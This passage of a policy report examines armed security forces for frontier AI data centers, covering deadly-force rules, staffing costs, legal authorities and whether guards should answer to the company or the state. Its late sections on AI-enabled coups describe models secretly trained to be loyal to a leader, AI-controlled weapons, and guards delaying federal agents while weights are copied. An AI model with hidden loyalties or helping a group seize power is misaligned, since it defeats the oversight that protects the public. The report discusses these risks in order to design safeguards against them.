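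| An unarmed technician walks out with a drive | Arrest her and take the drive, but not shoot | A rule like the one for plutonium would permit a shooting that a court would probably find unconstitutional |
| A protester climbs the fence to film | Escort him out, or hold him for the police if state law allows | A photography offense would let guards arrest him for filming |

In the hardest case, four raiders run for the vehicle, and the one carrying the drives never had a gun. The draft lets guards shoot to stop the escape of someone who "has used or threatened" deadly force, so they could shoot at his armed companions but probably not at him. If Congress wrote "took part in an armed attack" instead, guards could shoot him too. A court might accept that, because *Garner* lets police use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect who has committed a crime involving threatened violence. But it might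 instead find that an unarmed man running away was no danger to anyone.

A guard would have a second or two to apply that distinction in the dark. The draft uses the narrower wording, so the guards' best chance of recovering the drives would be a barrier at the gate that stops the vehicle.

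## What would each option cost, and how soon could it work?

An armed force for the example site would probably cost between $7 million and $19 million a year, depending mainly on who trains the guards and to what standard. A frontier AI company could easily afford that at one campus. Lead times vary much more than costs, from days if a governor posts soldiers to years if the force requires a new federal law.

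### How many people the site needs

An employer pays a full-time guard for 2,080 hours a year. If leave and holidays take 200 of those hours and training takes 130, the guard spends 1,750 hours at a post. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five guards (8,760 ÷ 1,750).

Suppose the example site has 12 such posts:

| Post | On duty at all times | Guards employed |
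|---|---|---|
| Main gate | 2 | 10 |
| Data hall entrances | 2 | 10 |
| Alarm and camera room | 1 | 5 |
| Patrol of the fence and access road | 2 | 10 |
| Armed response team | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 12 | 60 |

The response team's size of 12 posts is an assumption, since no official standard sets one for data centers. An estimate from the think tank American Action Forum, probably from 2016, put about 9,000 security staff at 61 nuclear plants, which is nearly 150 per plant, or almost 30 on duty at a time. Those plants must be able to stop a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. A data center that expected the same attackers would need more than 12 posts.

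A company might save money by leaving the response to the police. A proposed NRC rule would let reactor owners do this, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*. The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, considers local officers an inadequate substitute for on-site guards. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) gives some support to that view. In its model of a hypothetical small reactor, an off-site force had to be larger than an on-site one because the attackers could take up strong positions inside before help arrived. Thieves at a data center would be more likely to have left with the weights by then.

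### What each guard costs

The cheapest guards with any federal role work for contractors, and public budgets show roughly what they cost. Government Executive reported that the Federal Protective Service spent nearly $1.7 billion on contract guards in fiscal year 2024, or about $130,000 for each of its roughly 13,000 guards. Courthouse guards, who are specially deputized, cost slightly less. U.S. Courts' *Court Security*, the judiciary's budget request for fiscal 2027, shows $563.0 million for 4,784.5 positions in 2026, or about $118,000 each, and the 2027 request works out to $121,000 each. These figures are what the government pays contractors, so the guards themselves earn less.

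Guards at nuclear weapons sites cost more than twice as much. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists a 2026 protective force budget of $666.0 million and "more than 2,200" officers, or at most $303,000 per officer. The 2027 request would raise that to $313,000. The money also covers training, weapons and vehicles. In 2003 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General expected a slightly larger force to cost just over $251 million a year, about $108,000 per officer. Inflation explains only part of the increase.

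Data center guards might not need training to defend a plutonium store. The Department of Energy's science laboratories are a closer comparison, because their guards already protect data centers that support the Genesis Mission, the government's program to use AI in science. The department's *Safeguards and Security FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $113.4 million for physical security, about 90 percent of it for labor, and counts nearly 550 staff. Labor therefore costs roughly $186,000 per person, although the staff includes specialists as well as guards.

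For federal officers, the best available guide to cost is the Energy Department force that escorts nuclear weapons by road. Its 2027 budget request includes $109.2 million in pay and benefits for 506 federal employees, or $216,000 each. Travel, support contracts and other expenses bring the total to $285,000 per employee. Some of these employees are pilots and office staff, so this figure is also approximate.

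The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimating the Costs of Troop Deployments to U.S. Cities* (2026) puts the cost of deploying 1,000 National Guard members at $18 million to $21 million a month, depending on local prices, or $216,000 to $252,000 per person for a full year. Lodging and meals make up about 40 to 47 percent of the daily cost, so a unit whose members went home after their shifts would be much cheaper.

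For the example site's 60 people, these rates give the following estimates:

| Rate | Year of figures | Per person | 60 people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courthouse guards | 2026 | $118,000 | $7.1 million |
| Contract guards at federal buildings | 2024 | $130,000 | $7.8 million |
| Security staff at Energy Department science laboratories | 2027 request | $186,000 | $11.1 million |
| Federal nuclear escort force | 2027 request | $216,000–285,000 | $13.0–17.1 million |
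| National Guard | 2026 | $216,000–252,000 | $13.0–15.1 million |
| Guards at nuclear weapons sites | 2026 and 2027 request | $303,000–313,000 | $18.2–18.8 million |

Each extra post would add between $0.6 million and $1.6 million a year. If the company copied a nuclear plant and employed 150 people at the weapons-site rate, it would pay about $45 million to $47 million. The example site already employs some guards, so the additional cost would be less than the totals in the table. None of the figures includes damages for a wrongful shooting.

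### How that compares with the data center

Larry Fink estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs at least $50 billion. The most expensive 60-person force would cost about 0.04 percent of that each year. A campus a tenth of the size needs nearly as many guards, since it still has a gate, a fence and a data hall, but the force would still cost only about 0.4 percent of what the campus cost each year.

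The number of buildings affects the cost more. A company with readable copies of its weights in 20 data centers would pay a total of $140 million to $380 million a year to give each one the same force. It could reduce that total by keeping its most dangerous models in fewer places.

*Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, estimates that AI infrastructure needs at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defenses by 2030. Even if all $2 billion were spent on guards over four years, it would pay for 60-person forces at only about 27 to 70 campuses. A national program covering every large data center would therefore cost far more than $2 billion.

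Barriers are cheap by comparison because the company pays most of the cost once. Congress provided $127.5 million in 2022 and 2023 to strengthen federal courthouses with break-resistant glass, automatic door locks and fencing that is hard to climb. By March 2026, 38 of the 67 projects were complete or fully funded, at an average of no more than about $3.3 million each, but only three were complete. A private owner that doesn't have to follow federal procurement rules should be able to install a gate barrier much faster.

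### Who would pay

The company would pay for guards who stay on its contractor's payroll, whether they are federally deputized, hold state police commissions or have no special powers. A cleared contractor might recover part of the cost through the prices it charges the government. Designation as critical infrastructure brings no money for a ground force, and the grants in Senator Cotton's bill are for defense against drones.

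A federal agency that rented space at the site would pay the Federal Protective Service two kinds of fee. The basic fee funds the service's general work. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) recorded $396 million in basic fees by late August of fiscal 2025. That averages about $44,000 for each of the roughly 9,000 facilities that GAO (2025) counted, which is less than the cost of one guard.

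The second fee covers the guards and equipment at each building, and the service divides it among the federal tenants according to their share of the federal space. An agency that rented one suite in an otherwise private data center would be the only federal tenant, so it could owe the whole $7.8 million for 60 contract guards. It would probably refuse unless the company cut the rent to match. Keeping one federal officer on duty with the contract guards at all times would take five more people and bring the total to about $9 million.

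State or federal taxpayers would pay for soldiers. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate the cost of state active duty. Regular troops look cheaper because the government already pays their salaries. The office put the added cost of Marines in Los Angeles at $311 per Marine per day. At that rate, 60 Marines would add about $6.8 million a year to federal spending. The full cost would also include the value of whatever else those troops would have been doing.

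On government land, the company would probably pay for any guards at its own door. The nuclear weapons sites already charge outside customers a share of ordinary security costs and bill them directly for dedicated protection. A data center tenant would not automatically count as an outside customer, but the department would have little reason to offer it better terms. The site's own force would cover the outer fence, so the company could drop the gate and patrol posts. The remaining eight posts would need 40 guards and cost $12.1 million to $12.5 million a year at the weapons-site rate.

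A new statute could split the cost in several ways. Under the ten-clause draft, the guards would remain privately employed, so the company would presumably pay their wages and the Energy Department would pay for supervision. Congress could recover the department's share through a fee on listed sites. The fee would address the complaint that taxpayers were subsidizing a rich industry, but it would also make the department's supervisors dependent on the companies' money.

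The company can try to recover what it pays by charging customers more. A developer with 10 million paying customers would need less than $2 a year from each to cover the most expensive force at one site.

### What could happen in days

A governor could order Guard members to the example site as soon as a serious threat appeared. Keeping 60 soldiers there for three months would cost roughly $3.2 million to $3.8 million. The first to arrive would probably be military police or members already on duty nearby, and a full rotation would take longer to organize.

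Courts can act almost as quickly. The secretary of defense activated Guard members for Portland on September 28, 2025, and a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order on October 4. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Portland and Chicago deployments cost $47 million by the end of December, even though court orders kept the soldiers from their intended missions, because soldiers cost about as much when they are waiting as when they are on patrol. A governor acting under state law would have a stronger legal position than the president had in those cases.

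Special deputation can also happen within days, as it did for Elon Musk's guards, if the White House wants it and the Marshals Service waives its requirements.

### What would take months

An ordinary deputation would take months, mainly because the company would have to find 60 people with police training and experience. Having a Marshals Service deputy on site around the clock to supervise them would take five more people and cost at least another $1.1 million a year. State police commissions would probably take about as long, depending on the state's training rules.

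Federal guard contracts can be awarded fairly quickly when the government has already approved the suppliers. HigherGov's *Armed Guard II Services for various locations in Washington, DC* shows that the Federal Protective Service planned to seek bids for a $50 million to $100 million contract on January 26, 2026 and choose a winner by March 1. HigherGov's *Armed PSO Services in Northern Virginia* shows a planned four months between those steps for a larger contract. These were forecasts, and both contracts were to replace existing ones. At the example site, an agency would first have to sign a lease and agree on the security plan.

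Clearance as a defense contractor would probably take many months as well, and it would give the guards no new powers.

### What would take years

A large force of federal officers is slow to build. The Secret Service plans to hire thousands of officers and civilian staff through 2028, and Federal News Network's *Secret Service budget request amps up hiring goals* (2026) reported that the agency's 2027 request included 520 more special agent positions. The Energy Department's nuclear escort force has struggled to replace departing agents, despite a 10 percent salary supplement. An AI guard force would compete for many of the same recruits. Protecting 20 campuses with 60 federal officers each would take 1,200 officers, more than the 776 the Federal Protective Service had in 2025.

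New security rules also take years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed in 2018 to revise its security rules for advanced reactors, but its *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) still describes the revision as a proposal. After September 11, the NRC raised security at existing plants through orders and did not propose permanent rules until October 2006. It could issue those orders because it already licensed the plants, whereas no agency licenses AI developers. The NRC expected the final version of the permanent rules to cost the industry about $116 million at first and $39 million a year afterward, or very roughly $2 million and $600,000 per site.

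If Congress passed a guard law in 2027 and allowed temporary rules, the first guards might qualify in 2028. Under the ordinary process, they would more realistically qualify in the early 2030s. These dates are guesses, and they assume Congress acts.

How soon a company could move to government land depends on construction, and the planned dates range from fiscal 2027 at Fort Bliss to 2031 at Paducah. A company that started negotiating now would probably be closer to the later date.

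### Cost, payer and lead time for each option

The costs below are annual estimates for the 12-post force, except where the table gives another basis. Lead times begin when the company or government decides to act.

| Option | Cost | Who pays | Lead time | Main legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure designation | No new force | Company, for any guards it adds | Months for the label | DHS decision; police powers would need a statute |
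| Cleared contractor | $7–8 million, without new powers | Company; perhaps partly the government through contract prices | Many months | Agency sponsorship and approval of the site |
| State police commissions | $7–8 million | Company | Months | A state law that allows them, and an authority willing to grant them |
| Federal Protective Service | $8–9 million with mostly contract guards; $13–17 million with only federal officers | Tenant agency; perhaps the company through lower rent | Months for contract guards; years for many new officers | Federal lease |
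| Special deputation | $7–8 million | Company; perhaps the Marshals Service for supervision | Days with White House backing; otherwise months | Justice Department approval, on a weak legal basis |
| National Guard | $1.1–1.3 million a month | State, or the Pentagon under Title 32 | Days | Governor's order; the defense secretary's approval for federal money |
| Regular troops | $7 million on top of normal pay | Federal taxpayers | Days | A foreign attack or an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act |
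| Government land | $12–13 million for 40 guards, plus a new campus | Company | One to five years or more | Lease; a statute for arrests over theft of private weights |
| New federal statute | $11–19 million | Company for wages; taxpayers or a fee for supervision | Two years at best, perhaps five or more | Act of Congress, then agency rules |

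## Should the force answer to the company or to the state?

The stronger reasons for preferring one employer over the other concern what each might do with the force. A company might use it to obstruct the law, and a government might use it to take control of an AI developer. Quality of protection is a weaker reason, because experience at nuclear weapons sites doesn't show that federal guards protect a building better than contractors' guards do.

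### The case for a company force

A company can hire, move and dismiss guards faster than a government can, and guards who stay at one site get to know it well. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, reviewed nuclear security for the energy secretary in 2012. In a letter that the U.S. House of Representatives (2013) printed in a hearing record, he described a visit to Calvert Cliffs, a commercial nuclear plant in Maryland. Guards there were expected to report a machine that sounded unusual, and managers had to find the cause and explain it to the guard. At a data center, a guard who knows the night staff is less likely to mistake a technician for an intruder.

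A single employer also makes an emergency easier to manage. During a raid, somebody may have to shut down the servers to make the weights on them unreadable. If the guards and the technicians both work for the company, one manager can give all the orders.

The company would pay for the force and would lose a great deal if thieves took its model, so it has good reason to choose competent guards. It has less reason to prevent harm to other people. If a stolen model helped someone make a biological weapon, the company would bear only a small part of the damage, so it might spend less on guards than the public would want.

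Finally, a company force keeps armed government officers out of a private developer's facilities, which matters to anyone who thinks the state is the actor most likely to abuse advanced AI.

### The case for a public force

Two senior Energy Department officials, Linton Brooks and Glenn Podonsky, made the moral argument for federal guards in a 2004 memorandum. They concluded that people asked to kill or die for their country deserve "the unmistakable full measure of government involvement and support". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that supports using federal guards, quoted the memorandum (POGO 2007).

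Public command also removes the profit motive from decisions about force. A security company can save money by leaving posts empty, and it has a reason to hide an unjustified shooting because it may lose its contract if it admits one. A government agency can hide its mistakes too, but it faces more outside scrutiny. Critics of Senator Cotton's drone bill raise similar objections to giving companies public powers.

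The last argument is specific to AI. A company whose model is far more capable than anyone else's might gain unusual economic and political influence, and its opponents would not want it to also have armed guards loyal to it.

### Whether federal guards would do better

In 2008, Congress asked GAO to examine this question for the more than 2,000 contractor guards protecting six Energy Department sites with weapons-grade nuclear material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) compared improving the contractor system with making the guards federal employees. The comparison covered the quality of the guards, consistency between sites, federal oversight, the risk of strikes, and cost.

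GAO concluded that neither contractor guards nor federal guards were "overwhelmingly superior" and that either could work if the department managed them well. Contractors seemed better able to hire quickly and remove poor performers, but their guards could strike. Federal guards would be easier to move between sites and to train to one standard. GAO also thought people exaggerated the difference by comparing the best version of one with the worst version of the other.

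It could not estimate the costs reliably because overtime made up as much as half of the guards' pay for hours worked, and nobody had decided what hours federal guards would work.

A department working group recommended federal guards in 2004, but it did not weigh the costs and benefits or plan the change. Podonsky (2010) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Glenn S. Podonsky* that later studies had found legal obstacles. Guards wanted to keep their jobs automatically when the force became federal and to be able to retire after 20 years, and both would have required legislation. In January 2009 the department rejected federal guards because it expected the change to cost a lot and improve security little, if at all. It tried instead to give contractor guards better careers and retirement options. GAO found limited progress and suggested that the department might have to reconsider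 federal guards if those reforms failed.

The guards could have been worse off as federal employees. They would have had to compete for their own jobs, with veterans getting preference, and many would have taken a pay cut. A company that handed its guard force to the government might likewise lose the people who knew the building best.

The federal agents who escort nuclear weapons by road are the closest comparison to contractor guards. In 2008 new agents had 21 weeks of basic training, and agents spent about a third of their working time in training, more than most contractor guards did. But the agents drive convoys on public highways, so they would need more training whoever employed them. Neither group had fought off a real attempt to steal nuclear material. In GAO's tests at ordinary federal buildings, contract guards and the veterans department's own police both missed prohibited items.

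GAO's study is also somewhat reassuring about the risk that private guards will abuse police powers. Guards at the six sites had last made an unassisted arrest under their federal authority more than 25 years earlier. Officials worried about lawsuits and distracting the guards from protecting nuclear material. However, these sites keep the public at a distance, and guards at a data center with protesters outside would have many more chances to overreach.

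### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They cut through three fences and defaced the building that stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. The site's planned security budget that year was about $150 million.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes failures by several guards. One didn't notice the activists on his camera. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards mistook hammering on the wall for maintenance work. The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things from their backpacks.

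The guards on duty were only part of the cause. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. One contractor employed the guards while another maintained the cameras and alarms, and the two had different priorities. The guard contractor had also ended nightly interior patrols and planned to cut 70 jobs after the government told the site to prepare for a smaller security budget.

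The break-in was as much a failure of public supervision as of private guarding. Federal supervisors knew about the backlog of repairs, but they told the inspector general that they could no longer intervene because a new policy left contractors to assess their own work. The supervisors had given the site high ratings based on those self-assessments.

Private discipline was faster, though not necessarily fairer. The guard company fired the first officer, Kirk Garland, within two weeks, and POGO complained in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he alone had been punished for the failure. The department later ended the guard company's contract and removed or reassigned six federal officials. By March 2013 it had fired no federal employees, and some disciplinary cases were still open.

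The guard company also had trouble with honest testing. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. Inspectors had to rewrite the test.

Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Augustine and two other experts whether a different management structure would help. Donald Alston was a retired Air Force general, and Richard Meserve had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They disagreed about who should employ the guards:

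| Arrangement | Augustine | Alston | Meserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian guards | Best | Best | Probably not justified |
| Guards and equipment both under the site's operator | Third | Clearest command, but operators may lack security skills | Best |
| Guards and equipment both under a separate security contractor | Second | Less risky than the old Y-12 system | Workable, but harder to coordinate |
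| Guards and equipment under different contractors, as at Y-12 | Undesirable | Mixed record | A cause of the failure |
| Soldiers | Unacceptable | Least attractive | Not suitable |

Augustine said he normally preferred private enterprise, but he thought a paramilitary job that might require deadly force called for the greatest possible authority. Meserve thought the arguments were closely balanced. He doubted that the benefits justified the expense and noted that federal employees would be harder to discipline. POGO's *Experts* replied that Meserve had listed several important benefits, including an end to strikes.

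Augustine nevertheless concluded that the management structure only contributed to the break-in, and put most of the blame on "a pervasive culture of tolerating the intolerable and accepting the unacceptable". Federal guards might have grown just as careless if they had worked with a broken camera and a false alarm every few minutes.

### Strikes and other absences

Guards at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, went on strike for 44 days in 2007. They feared, among other things, that tougher fitness standards would end their careers before they could retire. POGO (2007) reported that their replacements worked 72 hours a week and were too few for inspectors to run a realistic security test. The Energy Department's security chief was confident that the plant was protected for the first 10 to 12 days, but "very concerned" about a longer period.

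The head of NNSA later took a more favorable view, writing in 2009 that the agency had shown it could manage strikes with replacement guards. Augustine was less sure, because several sites' union contracts could expire at about the same time. An AI company might have even fewer trained guards to borrow during a strike.

Guards can also informally refuse to work. Associated Press (2014) reported that the Pantex contractor had fired 11 guards it accused of calling in sick to avoid a drill. Their union denied the accusation.

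Federal employees can't legally strike, which is an advantage for a public force, but the ban doesn't guarantee that they will come to work. Air traffic controllers struck illegally in 1981, and President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. During the long government shutdown in late 2025, controllers worked without pay, and the government cut flights partly because of absences. A company can keep paying its guards when Congress fails to pass a budget.

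### Homestead and the Anti-Pinkerton Act

Americans distrusted private armed forces long before AI. In July 1892, during a labor dispute at its works in Homestead, Pennsylvania, Carnegie Steel sent for about 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. They arrived by barge and fought a gun battle with the workers that killed at least ten people. The Pinkertons surrendered, and the governor sent thousands of state troops to take control of the town.

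Congress responded in 1893 with the Anti-Pinkerton Act. The act restricted only the government, so Carnegie Steel could have hired the same men again. The U.S. Code's *Employment of detective agencies; restrictions* still bars the government from employing anyone who works for the Pinkerton agency or a "similar organization".

The law once put ordinary guard contracts at risk. GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, held in *B-180257* (1976) that a firm licensed as a detective agency could not supply guards to a federal agency. In 1977, a federal appeals court limited the law to organizations that hire out quasi-military armed forces, and GAO accepted that reading. GAO's *Brian X. Scott* (2006) even allowed contracts for armed guards at bases and on convoys in Iraq.

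Under the federal procurement rule *Services of quasi-military armed forces*, a company doesn't become a quasi-military force merely because its guards are armed. The Anti-Pinkerton Act's ban on hiring such forces would therefore probably not stop an agency from hiring contract guards for a data center. It would do even less to stop a developer from building its own force with its own money.

### A company with a powerful model and armed guards

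A person who tries to seize power illegally normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might need very few human supporters. The leader of an AI company could also secretly train models to be loyal to him, including models that later control military robots.

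Wiblin's interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), discusses three possible routes to power. Plotters might take over existing armed forces, elected leaders might use AI to dismantle checks on their authority, or a private group might build its own AI-controlled force, which the interview calls "self-built hard power". The third route is the most relevant to a company's guards.

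A human force at the example site falls far short of that. It would have only 12 guards on duty at a time, and the nearest police department could call for help from thousands of officers and soldiers. The guards would also be witnesses who might refuse or report an illegal order, as long as the company could not punish them for it.

The company could more plausibly use its guards to buy time. Suppose federal agents came with a warrant because they suspected that executives were hiding a dangerous model. Guards at the gate could hold them up for half an hour while someone inside deleted records or copied the weights to another site. Obstructing the agents would be a crime, but the evidence might already be gone. Guards with police powers could also intimidate employees who wanted to speak to a regulator.

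Automation would make a private force more dangerous. If the company replaced its guards with armed drones or robots controlled by its own model, no guard would be left to refuse an order, and any hidden loyalty in the model would extend to the weapons. A law that arms private guards should therefore require a person to make every decision to use deadly force, and bar a developer from letting its own models control weapons at its sites.

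### A government with guards inside a developer

Putting the guards under federal command would not remove the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because they worry about heads of government as well as company executives. A president with loyal officers at every leading developer would be well placed to take the models.

American presidents have used force against uncooperative companies before. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied federal labor orders. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* about eight weeks later. The government could give the mills back, but if officers copied a model's weights, a court that ordered them to delete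 the copy might never know whether they complied.

Having government officers guard the facility would make an unlawful seizure quicker and less visible, because they would already be inside and would know which doors led to the data hall. Their guard duty wouldn't give the government a legal right to take anything. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in 2026, could also use the guards to apply lesser pressure, by delaying employees at the gate or threatening to withdraw the officers.

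A president prepared to break the law could send the FBI or the Army to a site with private guards, and the guards would not stop him. Private command therefore protects a company mainly against officials who want to avoid an open confrontation. Those officials would have to send outsiders to the gate, and the company would have time to call a lawyer and the press.

Both dangers are greatest when one person controls the weapons and has access to the weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several parties share access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. The same reasoning favors dividing authority over the guards, as long as they still know whose orders to follow during a raid.

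### Mixed designs

Private guards under federal supervision, as in the ten-clause draft, would be the simplest mixture of company and state control. Y-12 had a similar system and its security still failed, so supervision on paper is not enough. Federal inspectors would have to test the alarms and guards themselves, without warning, and have the power to order repairs. Augustine also recommended rotating the people who oversee a site so that they don't get too close to those they inspect. One manager should be responsible for the guards, cameras and alarms together.

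A second design would station a small government response team inside a privately guarded facility. Meserve considered a version of this for the nuclear sites, with federal employees in the armed posts and contractors in the others. He thought it would cost less than putting federal employees in every post and would reflect the special federal role of people authorized to use deadly force. But it would complicate command and leave armed officers with fewer jobs to move into as they got older.

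At the example site, the five-person response post would need 25 federal officers, and contractors would supply the other 35 guards. At the rates for the nuclear escort force and for contract guards at courthouses and federal buildings, this would cost about $9.5 million to $11.7 million a year, several million dollars less than an all-federal force. The officers would still need a legal basis for protecting private property, probably a new statute.

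A state could give police powers to only a few of the company's guards. When GAO studied Savannah River, only 26 of its contractor guards, about 5 percent of the force, were state constables. Site officials said this left the other guards free to concentrate on protecting nuclear material. A data center could have one or two guards with police powers on each shift. Fewer people could then misuse those powers, but the guards who held them would still work for the company.

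Splitting command between the company and the state needs the most careful planning. The wartime Army let companies run their plant guards from day to day but could take over in an emergency. This arrangement can work only if everyone knows when control passes from one to the other. Augustine's rule for nuclear sites was that the security chain of command should have complete control during an incident. The example site could apply that rule from the moment an alarm sounds until the team leader declares the building safe. The company's engineers would keep the authority to shut down the servers, since the team would not know how to do it safely.

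Outside an emergency, neither side should be able to take over the site alone. The federal team would have no passwords or encryption keys, and would need a court order to remove weights or shut out the company's staff. The private guards would have to admit officers with a warrant. A log of every entry to the data hall, with a copy held by an inspector general, would help show whether either side had broken the rules.

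The company would also need a plan in case it lost the federal team to a budget dispute, a national emergency or a quarrel with the White House. It could train some of its gate guards to take over the response posts for a few weeks, though they probably wouldn't have the federal officers' legal powers.
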